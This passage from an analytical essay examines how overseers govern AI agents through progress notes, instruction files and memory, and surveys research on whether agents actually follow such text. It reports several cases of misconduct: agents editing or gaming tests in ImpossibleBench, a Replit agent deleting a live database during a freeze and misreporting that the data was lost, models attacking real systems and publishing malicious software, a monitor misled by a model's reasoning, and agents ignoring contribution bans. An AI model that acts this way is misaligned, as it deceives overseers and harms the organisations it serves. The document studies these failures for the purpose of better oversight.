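How long an overseer has to act also depends on the artifact. A tool call takes effect immediately, but a false entry in the progress file may do no harm until the next session begins, so an overseer can read and correct the notes overnight. A command that would delete the customer database has to be stopped before it runs, by a constraint or an approval step.

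People can save time by knowing what to look for. One of the laboratory's tasks was to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong.

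This check is quick, but it would miss another error Ryo described. Python numbers the items in a list from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label ends up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs normally and the plot looks plausible.

Passi and Singh offer the leg plot as an example of monitoring, but the laboratory team ran agents under set conditions and examined the results afterwards instead of watching continuously. The case shows that an expert can choose informative cues, but not that the expert would notice a problem in time to stop a running agent. The examples also come from a team whose whole project was to look for agents' mistakes, while most overseers have other work to do.

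Overseers can also act before the agent starts, by telling it more about how to do the job. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. Detailed prompts steer an agent away from known mistakes, but somebody has to anticipate those mistakes, and the project's supervisor worried that such prompts could "smuggle a solution" into the test. A short prompt leaves more decisions to the agent and makes its assumptions easier to see. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but used more tokens.

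Better agents won't necessarily make timely action easier. Passi and Singh argue that people become complacent when a system works correctly most of the time, so its rare failures are harder to notice. The captain in Melbourne had trusted the laptop for the same reason. An organisation can make this worse by appointing an overseer without the time to read records or the authority to stop the agent. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

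### Should humans and AI regulate each other?

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI increasingly affects what people notice and which options they consider, even before they consciously deliberate. A supervisor's judgement may therefore already reflect the influence of the AI being supervised. They reject the idea of an overseer who controls an AI from outside, and propose treating the human and the AI as one system whose parts regulate each other. People would remain responsible for goals and values, and the AI would contribute abilities such as finding patterns in large amounts of data.

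The concern Gutoreva and colleagues raise applies directly to an overseer who relies on an agent's own summaries, because the agent has then chosen what the overseer will look at. They also distinguish how often people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. A manager who checks one session in ten may be checking enough sessions and still miss the ones that most need it.

The proposal is less convincing as a replacement for control. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated it, and that claims developed mainly for conversational systems may not apply to agents that work over long periods. An agent repairing a web application overnight, while nobody is working with it, isn't part of anyone's thinking. Many of their design measures, such as showing where information came from and prompting people to verify it when the stakes are high, would help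 a conventional supervisor just as much. And if the human and the agent disagree about whether to delete a database, one of them has to make the final decision.

### Goals and plans written as sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more ambitious claim for readable artifacts in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language are much less likely to escape human control than systems that acquire their goals through training.

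Their main example is the group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory covering its occupation, relationships and goals. A program recorded its experiences as sentences and gave the important ones to a language model, which wrote a plan for the next day. Someone who reads these sentences can predict what the agent will do from its beliefs and desires, roughly as people predict one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the agents need not have real beliefs or desires, as long as they behave as though they do.

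They think this design helps with three problems:

- **Reward misspecification:** designers reward something other than what they want. One agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one earned its reward for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick over. With a language agent, a person can write down the goal itself.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. An agent that had collected shields as protection against monsters went on collecting them where there were no monsters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can keep ends and means apart.
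- **Uninterpretability:** people can't tell why a neural network acted as it did. A language agent's stored beliefs and goals offer an explanation in familiar terms.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their estimate of the benefit on figures from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. If people build AI with general abilities, he puts the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. They believe language agents should lower this about tenfold. Both figures are judgements not based on observing such agents.

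The written goals affect behaviour only through the model that reads them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex, because it does most of the agent's thinking. The model was also trained, and some of their examples of training gone wrong are language models. Models trained on human approval tend to give users the answers they want to hear, and OpenAI's InstructGPT gave instructions for stealing without getting caught. Writing a goal in a file doesn't remove such tendencies from the model's weights.

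Current agents also differ from those in Smallville, where a program chose the memories and passed them to the model. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model decides when to open a file, so it can act without having the relevant sentence in its context window.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted their argument, noted that Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in IDA, an earlier approach with some similarities, and had proposed protections with significant drawbacks. The commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents. The commenter also asked what would happen after success, since making one kind of agent safe doesn't by itself make the world safe.

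Inchul Yum objected in 2024 that agents which are easier to align are also easier to misuse, because malicious people can direct them more reliably. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that the proper comparison is with a world in which AI develops without this approach. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, could also happen in that world, and the list omits the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to make less likely. The reply undermines Yum's overall conclusion, but Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that reducing one danger may increase the other. Overseeing an agent through its files creates a small version of the same problem, because anyone who gains permission to edit the files gains the same control over the agent as the overseer.

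### Premise 3: what the overseers read governs what the agent does

An exact statement of this premise has two parts:

- **Dependence:** if somebody changes the content of an artifact and nothing else, the agent's behaviour changes as an informed reader of the text would expect.
- **Coverage:** the agent does little of importance for reasons that leave no trace in the artifacts.

The comparison of two progress files that the Twin Otto case suggested is a test of dependence. Let x be the file that lists user management as failing, and y the file that lists it as passing. Let b be the event that the agent starts work on user management, and let c stand for everything else, including the weights, the instructions and the rest of the context window. Dependence then requires

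P(b | x, c) > P(b | y, c).

If the agent starts work on the feature in 80% of runs with the first file and 20% with the second, the difference is 60 percentage points. This difference is one measure of faithfulness, which is how much an agent's behaviour depends causally on a text's content.

Coverage is harder to establish. An experimenter can alter a sentence in a file, but can't list all the reasons that are missing from it. Otto's notebook is an example of dependence without coverage, because he relies on it for the museum's address but it doesn't contain his wish to go there.

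This premise matters for notes, instructions, plans and the chain of thought, which an overseer reads to predict the agent's behaviour or edits to change it. A model may follow one of these closely and disregard another, so experimenters have to test them separately. An overseer doesn't need the premise for permission settings or session logs, which are useful even if the agent never reads them.

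## When agents ignore what is written

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a text governs an agent. It compared Anthropic's coding agent with and without a file of standing instructions. One instruction was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which has no effect on the program. With the file, the agent put the comment in 67.7% of its functions. Without it, none of 524 functions had the comment. The file clearly caused the comments, but the agent still left them out of nearly a third of its functions.

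The agent's faithfulness to the instruction was therefore 67.7 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference d between two rates takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² runs with each version of the text, where p is the average of the two rates. Distinguishing 20% from 80% takes about 11 runs per version, and distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 400.

A text can improve an agent's work even if the agent isn't faithful to it. A heading such as "lessons from earlier work" might make a model more careful whatever the lessons are. Removing the text therefore tests only whether the agent does better with it. A test of faithfulness has to put different content in the same place, much as a drug trial compares a medicine with a placebo. An agent can also be faithful to a text that makes its work worse, as Otto would be if somebody wrote a wrong address in his notebook.

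### Replacing an agent's experience

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, ran such tests on agents that learn from past tasks while their weights stay fixed. These agents can store two kinds of text. Raw experience is the full trace of an earlier attempt, with every observation and action. Condensed experience is a short lesson that a model distils from such traces. When a new task x arrives, the software retrieves whatever seems relevant and adds it to the prompt:

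y = π_θ([x; M^raw(x); M^cond(x)])

Here π_θ is the model with fixed weights θ, M^raw(x) and M^cond(x) are the retrieved traces and lessons, the square brackets join the pieces into one text, and y is the model's output. An experimenter can alter the traces or the lessons without changing x or θ.

Zhao and colleagues used 13 models and 9 environments, including questions about Wikipedia articles, competition mathematics, simulated household chores and shopping websites. They tested four frameworks:

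- ExpeL gathers traces and lessons in advance and doesn't add to them later.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after each task.
- ReasoningBank also learns as it works, but it supplies the model only with lessons.
- G-Memory serves a team of agents, and has example traces collected beforehand, traces of the team's own work, and lessons.

They altered the stored text in five ways:

| Alteration | Traces | Lessons |
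|---|---|---|
| Empty | The heading stays, with nothing under it | The same |
| Shuffle | The steps appear in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Traces of unrelated tasks | Statements on another subject |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error codes in place of some words |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols in place of all the words |

For example, one question asked why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. The agent had a stored lesson to look up the exact name if search results were ambiguous. In the irrelevant version, the agent instead read that literature "contains various genres and styles".

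The traces mattered much more than the lessons. In these results, ALFWorld is the set of household chores and HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles:

| Framework and model | Environment | Alteration | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Irrelevant example traces | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | The team's own traces emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
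| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Lessons replaced with filler | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2 | ALFWorld | The team's own traces shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HotpotQA | Lessons altered in various ways | 53% | 47–56% |

The Qwen3 agents solved 41 fewer of ALFWorld's 134 tasks when given irrelevant traces, but only one fewer when meaningless symbols replaced the lessons. The HotpotQA results are less precise. With 100 questions, chance alone can move a score by up to about ten points, which could hide a real loss of several points.

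ReasoningBank gives the agent lessons without traces. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, success fell in all four groups of web tasks. But when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant statements or symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the agent may have benefited more from the presence or style of a block of text than from its meaning.

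Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so a larger model should write better ones. The larger models did solve more tasks, but they were just as insensitive to changes in the lessons as the smaller ones. The pattern also held for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have released stronger models since, and the result may not fully apply to them.

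### Why the lessons had so little effect

One explanation is that many lessons were vague or didn't fit the task. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user wanted the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed "Anker chargers" into the search box, saw unrelated products on the page, and followed a lesson about handling incomplete search results. It told the user there seemed to be none. The agent without lessons pressed Enter and found them. Other lessons distracted agents from the user's request or led them to stop before checking an answer.

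These cases also complicate the main result, because an agent that makes a mistake by following a lesson is still being faithful to it. If lessons help with some tasks and hurt in others, scrambling them can leave average performance about the same, even though they affected many individual runs.

Another explanation concerns how the model processes its prompt. Using the Qwen3 models, whose internals are open to researchers, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each part of the attention mechanism, they define a score

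IG = Aᵀ ⊙ |∂L/∂A|

where A is the table of attention strengths between tokens, L is a measure of how unlikely the model finds the output, ∂L/∂A is how much L would change if the attention changed, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. They then average the scores over each part of the prompt. Because this needs too much computing for long prompts, in practice they used a cheaper approximation.

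The lessons scored low in every layer and the traces scored moderately. In the later layers, the record of the current attempt scored highest, so the model seemed to rely mostly on what had just happened. However, the researchers measured this just before the agent's last action. If a lesson had influenced the agent's first search, the results of that search would already be in the record, and the lesson's influence would be counted as the record's.

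The last explanation is that some tasks don't require experience. Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two further sets of 100 questions, each of which requires combining several facts. On one set it scored 62 with its memory intact, 63 to 65 with altered traces and 63 to 65 with altered lessons. On the other it scored 48 with its memory intact, 43 to 47 with altered traces and 44 to 47 with altered lessons. The model could apparently answer about as many questions from what it had learned in training, so altering even the traces made little difference.

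### What a success rate can miss

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but most of their evidence consists of success rates, and an agent can change how it works without succeeding more or less often. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found this with the files, usually named AGENTS.md, that software projects use to give coding agents standing instructions. Files written by a project's own developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But agents used a package-management tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file named it, and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because projects that name uv are more likely to be set up for it, but agents also used such tools more when a file was present than when the experimenters had removed it. Somebody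 who counted only solved tasks could have concluded that the agents ignored the files.

The kind of text matters too. A lesson to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous is good advice, but a capable model probably does this anyway. If so, removing the lesson changes nothing, and the experiment can't show whether the model would have followed it. But a progress note that user management fails contains information the model can't have learned in training.

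Agents do seem to depend on stored facts that they need and can't get elsewhere. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a test of memory in systems that control robots, using tasks that can't be done reliably without knowing what happened earlier. The system made the right decision every time with its full memory, 53% of the time with no memory, and 51.5% of the time with shuffled records. In a separate test, swapping the stored fact for a different one changed all 401 decisions. The experimenters supplied the records, so the results don't show whether a working agent would write the fact down or find it again.

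*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies a case closer to the agent with a progress file. The researchers trained agents to keep notes in files, then copied each run when the harness first replaced the agent's context. One copy continued with its own notes, one with blank notes, and one with notes from a different task. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. In a shopping environment, blank notes lowered it by 29.4 points. These agents were trained to use their notes, so the result may not apply to an agent that is only told to keep them.

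Short guidance that is specific but wrong can also affect an agent. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), experimenters inserted plausible but mistaken advice into agents' memories. The advice did harm when an agent adopted it and failed to recover from the resulting mistake.

When an agent has both lessons and traces, the lessons may influence its behaviour less. This is a problem for overseers, most of whom would rather read the lessons, because a page of them takes a few minutes and a single trace can take half an hour. Deleting a bad lesson may not change the agent's behaviour either, especially if the traces a model distilled it from are still in memory. An overseer has better reason to trust a summary that contains facts about the current job, but should still test whether the agent acts on them.

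### Choosing memories by their effect

Some of this testing can be automatic. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposes a method that gives an agent only the memories that improve its answers. For each candidate memory, the model answers the user's request without any memory, with the candidate, and with an altered version of it. A scoring program compares each answer with the correct one, which produces two numbers:

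Utility = score with the memory − score without it

Stability = score with the memory − score with the altered memory

The method keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. Suppose an answer scores 0.4 without a memory, 0.9 with it and 0.5 with the altered version. The utility is 0.5 and the stability is 0.4, so the method keeps the memory.

Srivastava describes stability as robustness to alteration, but the formula gives a higher number when altering the memory does more damage, so it is closer to a measure of faithfulness. The rule also accepts a stability of exactly zero, so it would keep a memory that raises the score to 0.9 even if the altered version does equally well. An overseer who wants to exclude such placebos would have to require a stability clearly above zero.

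The method succeeded on 81.6% of 87 questions about long conversations and never adopted a memory that the experimenters had planted to mislead it. However, its scoring program needed the correct answers, and the method also used the benchmark's labels for harmful memories, neither of which a working agent has. Checking n memories takes 2n + 1 answers, or 21 for ten memories, before any repeats. The method is more practical for auditing a sample of stored memories, using old tasks with known results, than for choosing memories while an agent works.

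### How well coding agents follow instruction files

Instruction files are a good place to look for text that agents ignore, because many projects have them and, for at least some instructions, the code shows whether an agent complied. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made to real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

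These percentages are rough. A language model wrote the programs that checked compliance, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 67 tested the instruction correctly. About a quarter of the instructions applied to just one change, so compliance with them could only be 0% or 100%. Even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents followed 86% either always or never.

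The study also measures compliance, which isn't the same as faithfulness. An agent that always writes tests complies with an instruction to write tests even if it hasn't read the file. Voria and colleagues had no matching set of changes made without the instruction, so they can't say how many of the compliant changes the files caused. Many instructions leave no trace in the finished code. An instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code for common faults, is clear, but an overseer would have to look for the command in the session log.

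An instruction's wording can matter even when its meaning stays the same. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a rule much like McMillan's to the instruction files of 86 tasks, in four versions. They counted a session as compliant only if every new or modified function had the comment:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
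|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" to every function | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet 5, the choice between "add" and "never" changed compliance by 54 percentage points, although a person would expect all four versions to have the same effect. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so they can't be sure that the grammatical form made the difference. The two models with low scores also ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which may have contributed. Even so, an overseer can't tell from reading a rule how reliably an agent will follow it.

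### Instructions that fade

An agent can become less likely to follow an instruction even though the file containing it hasn't changed. In McMillan's sessions, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) At that rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time at first would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later. The decline was uneven, however, and depended on the task. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built a dashboard, but showed no steady fall when it added a login system. McMillan designed the experiment to answer other questions and noticed this pattern while analysing the results, so a separate test is needed.

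McMillan originally set out to test the effect of the file itself, varying its length from 25 to 500 lines, moving the instruction within it, splitting the guidance among several files, and adding a second file that contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. The task had a much larger effect, with agents complying in 71.3% of functions when building the dashboard but only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar.

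Prohibitions may fade faster than instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) offers an explanation. When an agent follows an instruction to add something, its output contains examples that prompt it to continue, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples. By the 25th turn of a conversation, a ban from the second turn competes with everything the model has read and written since. McMillan's instruction was to add something and compliance still declined, so examples in the agent's own output don't always sustain compliance.

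An instruction can also disappear from the context window. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which compaction silently erased constraints and summaries kept only a small share of the side conditions that experimenters had inserted. The agents then broke those conditions. Strictly speaking, an agent hasn't ignored an instruction it no longer has. The overseer can still read the instruction in the file, but needs to check the text the harness sent to see whether the agent still had it.

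### Bans that agents disregard

Some open-source projects forbid contributions written by AI. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked four agents to fix problems in such projects. In 118 runs, no agent declined because of the ban. The agents had usually not read it. Across all the kinds of rules studied, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting files that the harness loads automatically.

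Yang and colleagues then copied the ban into a file that the harness did load. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other three models never did. Finally, after an agent had broken the ban, they told it which clause it had violated and asked it to correct this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. When the rule was to run certain checks before submitting, the same kind of message worked in 16 of 19 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 42 of 43 with the other three models.

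Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work and resist instructions to undo it. The original request to fix the problem also conflicted with the ban, and a model might reasonably give its user priority over a project's policy file. That justification is weaker once a message has pointed out the violation. All four models are older than the best now available, but the strongest among them was the least willing to withdraw. Yang and colleagues advise projects that want their bans followed to enforce them outside the agent, for example with an automatic check that blocks the contribution.

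In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit ignored a ban, with more serious results. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build software, and on the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database during what he called a "code and action freeze". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records that Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to alter code. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

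The deletion alone doesn't show why the instruction failed. It may have dropped out of the context window, or the model may have had it and acted against it. Replit didn't need to know the cause to prevent a repetition, because it could replace the instruction with constraints on what the agent could do. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

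## When agents reinterpret or rewrite what is written

The freeze that Replit's agent broke was clear enough to rule out deleting a database. Other actions are harder to classify, and an agent can defeat a freeze without ignoring it. Suppose a shop is about to hold a large sale, and it gives the agent that maintains its web application a new standing instruction: "Change nothing in production during the freeze." Production is the live system that customers use. The agent could defeat the instruction in three ways:

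- **Reinterpretation:** it runs a clean-up script that deletes old data from the live database, because it doesn't count routine maintenance as a change.
- **Rewriting:** it edits the instruction file so that the freeze ends on Tuesday instead of Friday.
- **Workaround:** it leaves production alone and updates a payment component on another server, which production loads automatically.

When an agent reinterprets a file, the overseer and the agent no longer understand it the same way. The words are unchanged, but they no longer help anyone predict what the agent will do. Rewriting destroys evidence, because the file no longer shows what the shop asked for. After a workaround, the file is intact and everybody understands it the same way, but it doesn't cover what the agent did. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, locking the file prevents rewriting,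 but the agent can still run the script or update the payment component.

### Does a clean-up script count?

The script runs at three every morning and deletes expired login sessions. It seems to break the freeze, since it removes rows from the live database. But the shop wants production to keep working as it did before, and the script was always part of that. Switching it off for the week would also change production, and the database might fill up during the sale.

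Suppose the scheduler fails one night and the agent starts the script by hand at nine. The script deletes the usual rows, but this time the agent has acted on production during a freeze.

The shop could define a change as any action on production except a job scheduled before the freeze. This covers the ordinary run at three, but it doesn't settle whether a job started by hand six hours late is still the scheduled job. Another sentence could settle that, but it would have unclear cases of its own. Such sentences are worth writing for situations people can foresee, but at some point somebody has to decide how the rule applies without further wording to guide them.

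### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's sceptic

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write a series of numbers by adding 2 each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and believes this continues the series in the same way. Perhaps the pupil understood the order as "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". The teacher can't refute this by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they fit both rules, and the pupil may misapply any explanation in the same way. Wittgenstein presents this as a paradox, in which a rule seems unable to determine what to do because any action can be made to agree with it on some interpretation.

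Saul Kripke develops this into an argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

On that reading the correct answer is 5, and the reading fits all the person's earlier sums. The sceptic claims that no fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind rules the reading out. One reply is that the person was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so how someone is disposed to answer does not establish how they should answer.

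An overseer faces a practical version of the sceptic's problem. Suppose the log shows that an agent changed nothing in production on thirty nights during earlier freezes. The agent may have been following the rule "change nothing" or the rule "change nothing unless the disk is nearly full". If the disk was never nearly full on those nights, both rules would produce the same log. The overseer can distinguish them by filling the disk of a test system, but only after thinking of the second rule.

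In the solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, a community accepts that someone means addition when that person's answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects them when they don't. Many philosophers, including Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and John McDowell, think Kripke misread the text. Wittgenstein goes on to call the paradox a misunderstanding, because people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and they show this in what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. The two sides disagree about whether a sceptical problem remains to be solved, but on both readings, training and shared practice do something that more text can't.

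This usually works well enough among people. Engineers who have been through several freezes at the company know that scheduled jobs keep running, that nobody starts one by hand without asking, and whom to ask. A newcomer from a stricter company might switch the script off on the first day, but a colleague would soon explain the practice.

### Plans in the rapids

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a related argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist about to run rapids may plan to keep left, go between two large rocks and then move right. The plan helps the canoeist start from a good position, but once in the current, the canoeist responds to the water with skills the plan doesn't describe. Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action. People use them to prepare for what they do and to explain it afterwards, but the plans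 don't determine each move.

Her evidence came from people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system interpreted their actions by matching them to a plan of the job. It could detect only a few of those actions, such as pressing a button, so users could completely misunderstand an instruction without the system detecting a problem.

An overseer who compares an agent's plan with its log can make the same mistake as the designers of the help system. The agent may depart from the plan for a good reason, such as finding that the user-management bug is in the login code. It may complete every listed step while misunderstanding the job. Comparing the plan with the log is a good way to find places to look, but the overseer then has to ask whether the departure served the plan's purpose.

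Some artifacts leave much less to interpret at the moment of action. A computer program, for example, runs without anybody interpreting it at the time, because somebody has answered the difficult questions in advance. If the shop blocks all writes to the production database, the block will also stop the clean-up script unless an engineer exempts it. The engineer therefore has to decide before the freeze whether it should cover the script. A constraint like this still requires judgement, but the judgement is made by a person whom the overseer can question.

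### What a model has instead of practice

A model learns much about how words are ordinarily used from the human writing in its training data, which includes plenty about freezes, outages and scheduled jobs. Further training with feedback partly serves the same purpose as a teacher's corrections. So a capable model probably reads an instruction much as a competent engineer from another company would.

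However, the model hasn't taken part in this shop's practice. An engineer corrected on Monday would remember the correction on Tuesday, but a model with fixed weights needs a note, which is another text to apply. Feedback in training can also teach the wrong lesson. If a model is rewarded for passing tests, it may learn to treat passing them as the purpose of any programming task.

Ordinary wording can have effects its author didn't expect. An engineer at Anthropic gave agents criteria for web design that included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". The phrase pushed the designs towards a particular look, which the engineer had not fully anticipated.

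A more serious case began with instructions that never stated which systems a model was allowed to attack. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. In these exercises, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

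A professional security tester learns to attack only what the client has authorised, and wouldn't treat a matching name as permission. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but without such clues it almost never questioned its assumption.

In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not been doing the task, and they were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly and that pursuing the task biased it, a problem Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

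The bias also affected people and software that relied on the model's explanation. In July, Anthropic had reported that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. In an Anthropic test, an automatic monitor that reads the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. The monitor relied on the model's account of the situation, so it was not an independent check.

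Developers can have agents agree on what counts as finished work before they begin. In Anthropic's web-application experiments, the agent that built the software and the agent that evaluated it defined "done" for the next stage in a shared file. For one stage, they agreed on 27 criteria, and the evaluator then tested the running program against them. This gave both agents the same specific tests, although two agents built on the same model could still agree on criteria that a customer would reject.

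### A marker that became a ruler

People also use artifacts in ways that nobody intended, and sometimes the work improves. On the MD-80's airspeed dial, an orange marker called the "salmon bug" shows the target speed. On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target. Hutchins describes how the pilot can check this without subtracting one speed from the other. The base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the scale, or five on each side of the target, so the speed is within the limit as long as the needle points to some part of the bug.

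No designer had planned this. The engineer who wrote the specification for the corresponding dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification gives a width for the bug's tip but none for its base. In the drawings, the base just fits between two large tick marks ten knots apart. The engineers wanted the bug to be easy to find without ever hiding more than one large tick, and this happened to make it the right size for the pilots' check.

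The pilots' method is harmless because it serves the purpose of the five-knot rule and anybody can check it against the numbers on the dial. It also leaves the speed bug unchanged. In the same way, an AI agent might use the dates in a project's version history to find which change broke user management, even if the developers kept that history only as a backup. An overseer who prohibited every unplanned use of an artifact would lose improvements like these.

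Even so, the overseer loses some understanding. The specification did not record that pilots used the width of the base as a ruler, so a manufacturer could have widened it without realising that this would make their measurements wrong. Similarly, if an agent depends on the version history, a developer who tidies up old entries might cause a failure that nobody can explain. The agent should therefore record such uses in its notes.

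### Passing tests that contradict the specification

When software tests conflict with written instructions, an agent has to choose which to follow. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. The models were told to follow the specification, so they could pass the tests only by violating it. On realistic software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test had been altered and 54% of the time when the tests also contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, it passed 2.9% of the time.

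The models used four methods, which differ in what they do to the tests:

| What the agent did | Kind | Does write-protecting the tests stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the tests | Rewriting | Yes |
| Wrote code that recognises a test and gives the answer it expects | Workaround | No |
| Made the program count its calls, so that the same input can give different answers | Workaround | No |
| Returned a value that the computer treats as equal to anything | Workaround | No |

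An agent that uses any of the last three methods can truthfully report that it obeyed the order not to modify the tests. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, so write-protection was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, but less so with GPT-5, which used all four methods. Hiding the tests altogether brought the rate close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks, where they needed the tests to guide their work.

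Clearer instructions reduced cheating, but by very different amounts. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. Under stricter instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. On the larger projects, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

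Letting the models ask for help made more difference there. When Zhong and colleagues allowed them to end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Human engineers who are unsure whether the clean-up script counts can ask someone. An agent that has to submit an answer, and gets the failed tests back after each unsuccessful attempt, has more reason to find a reading of the instructions that lets it finish.

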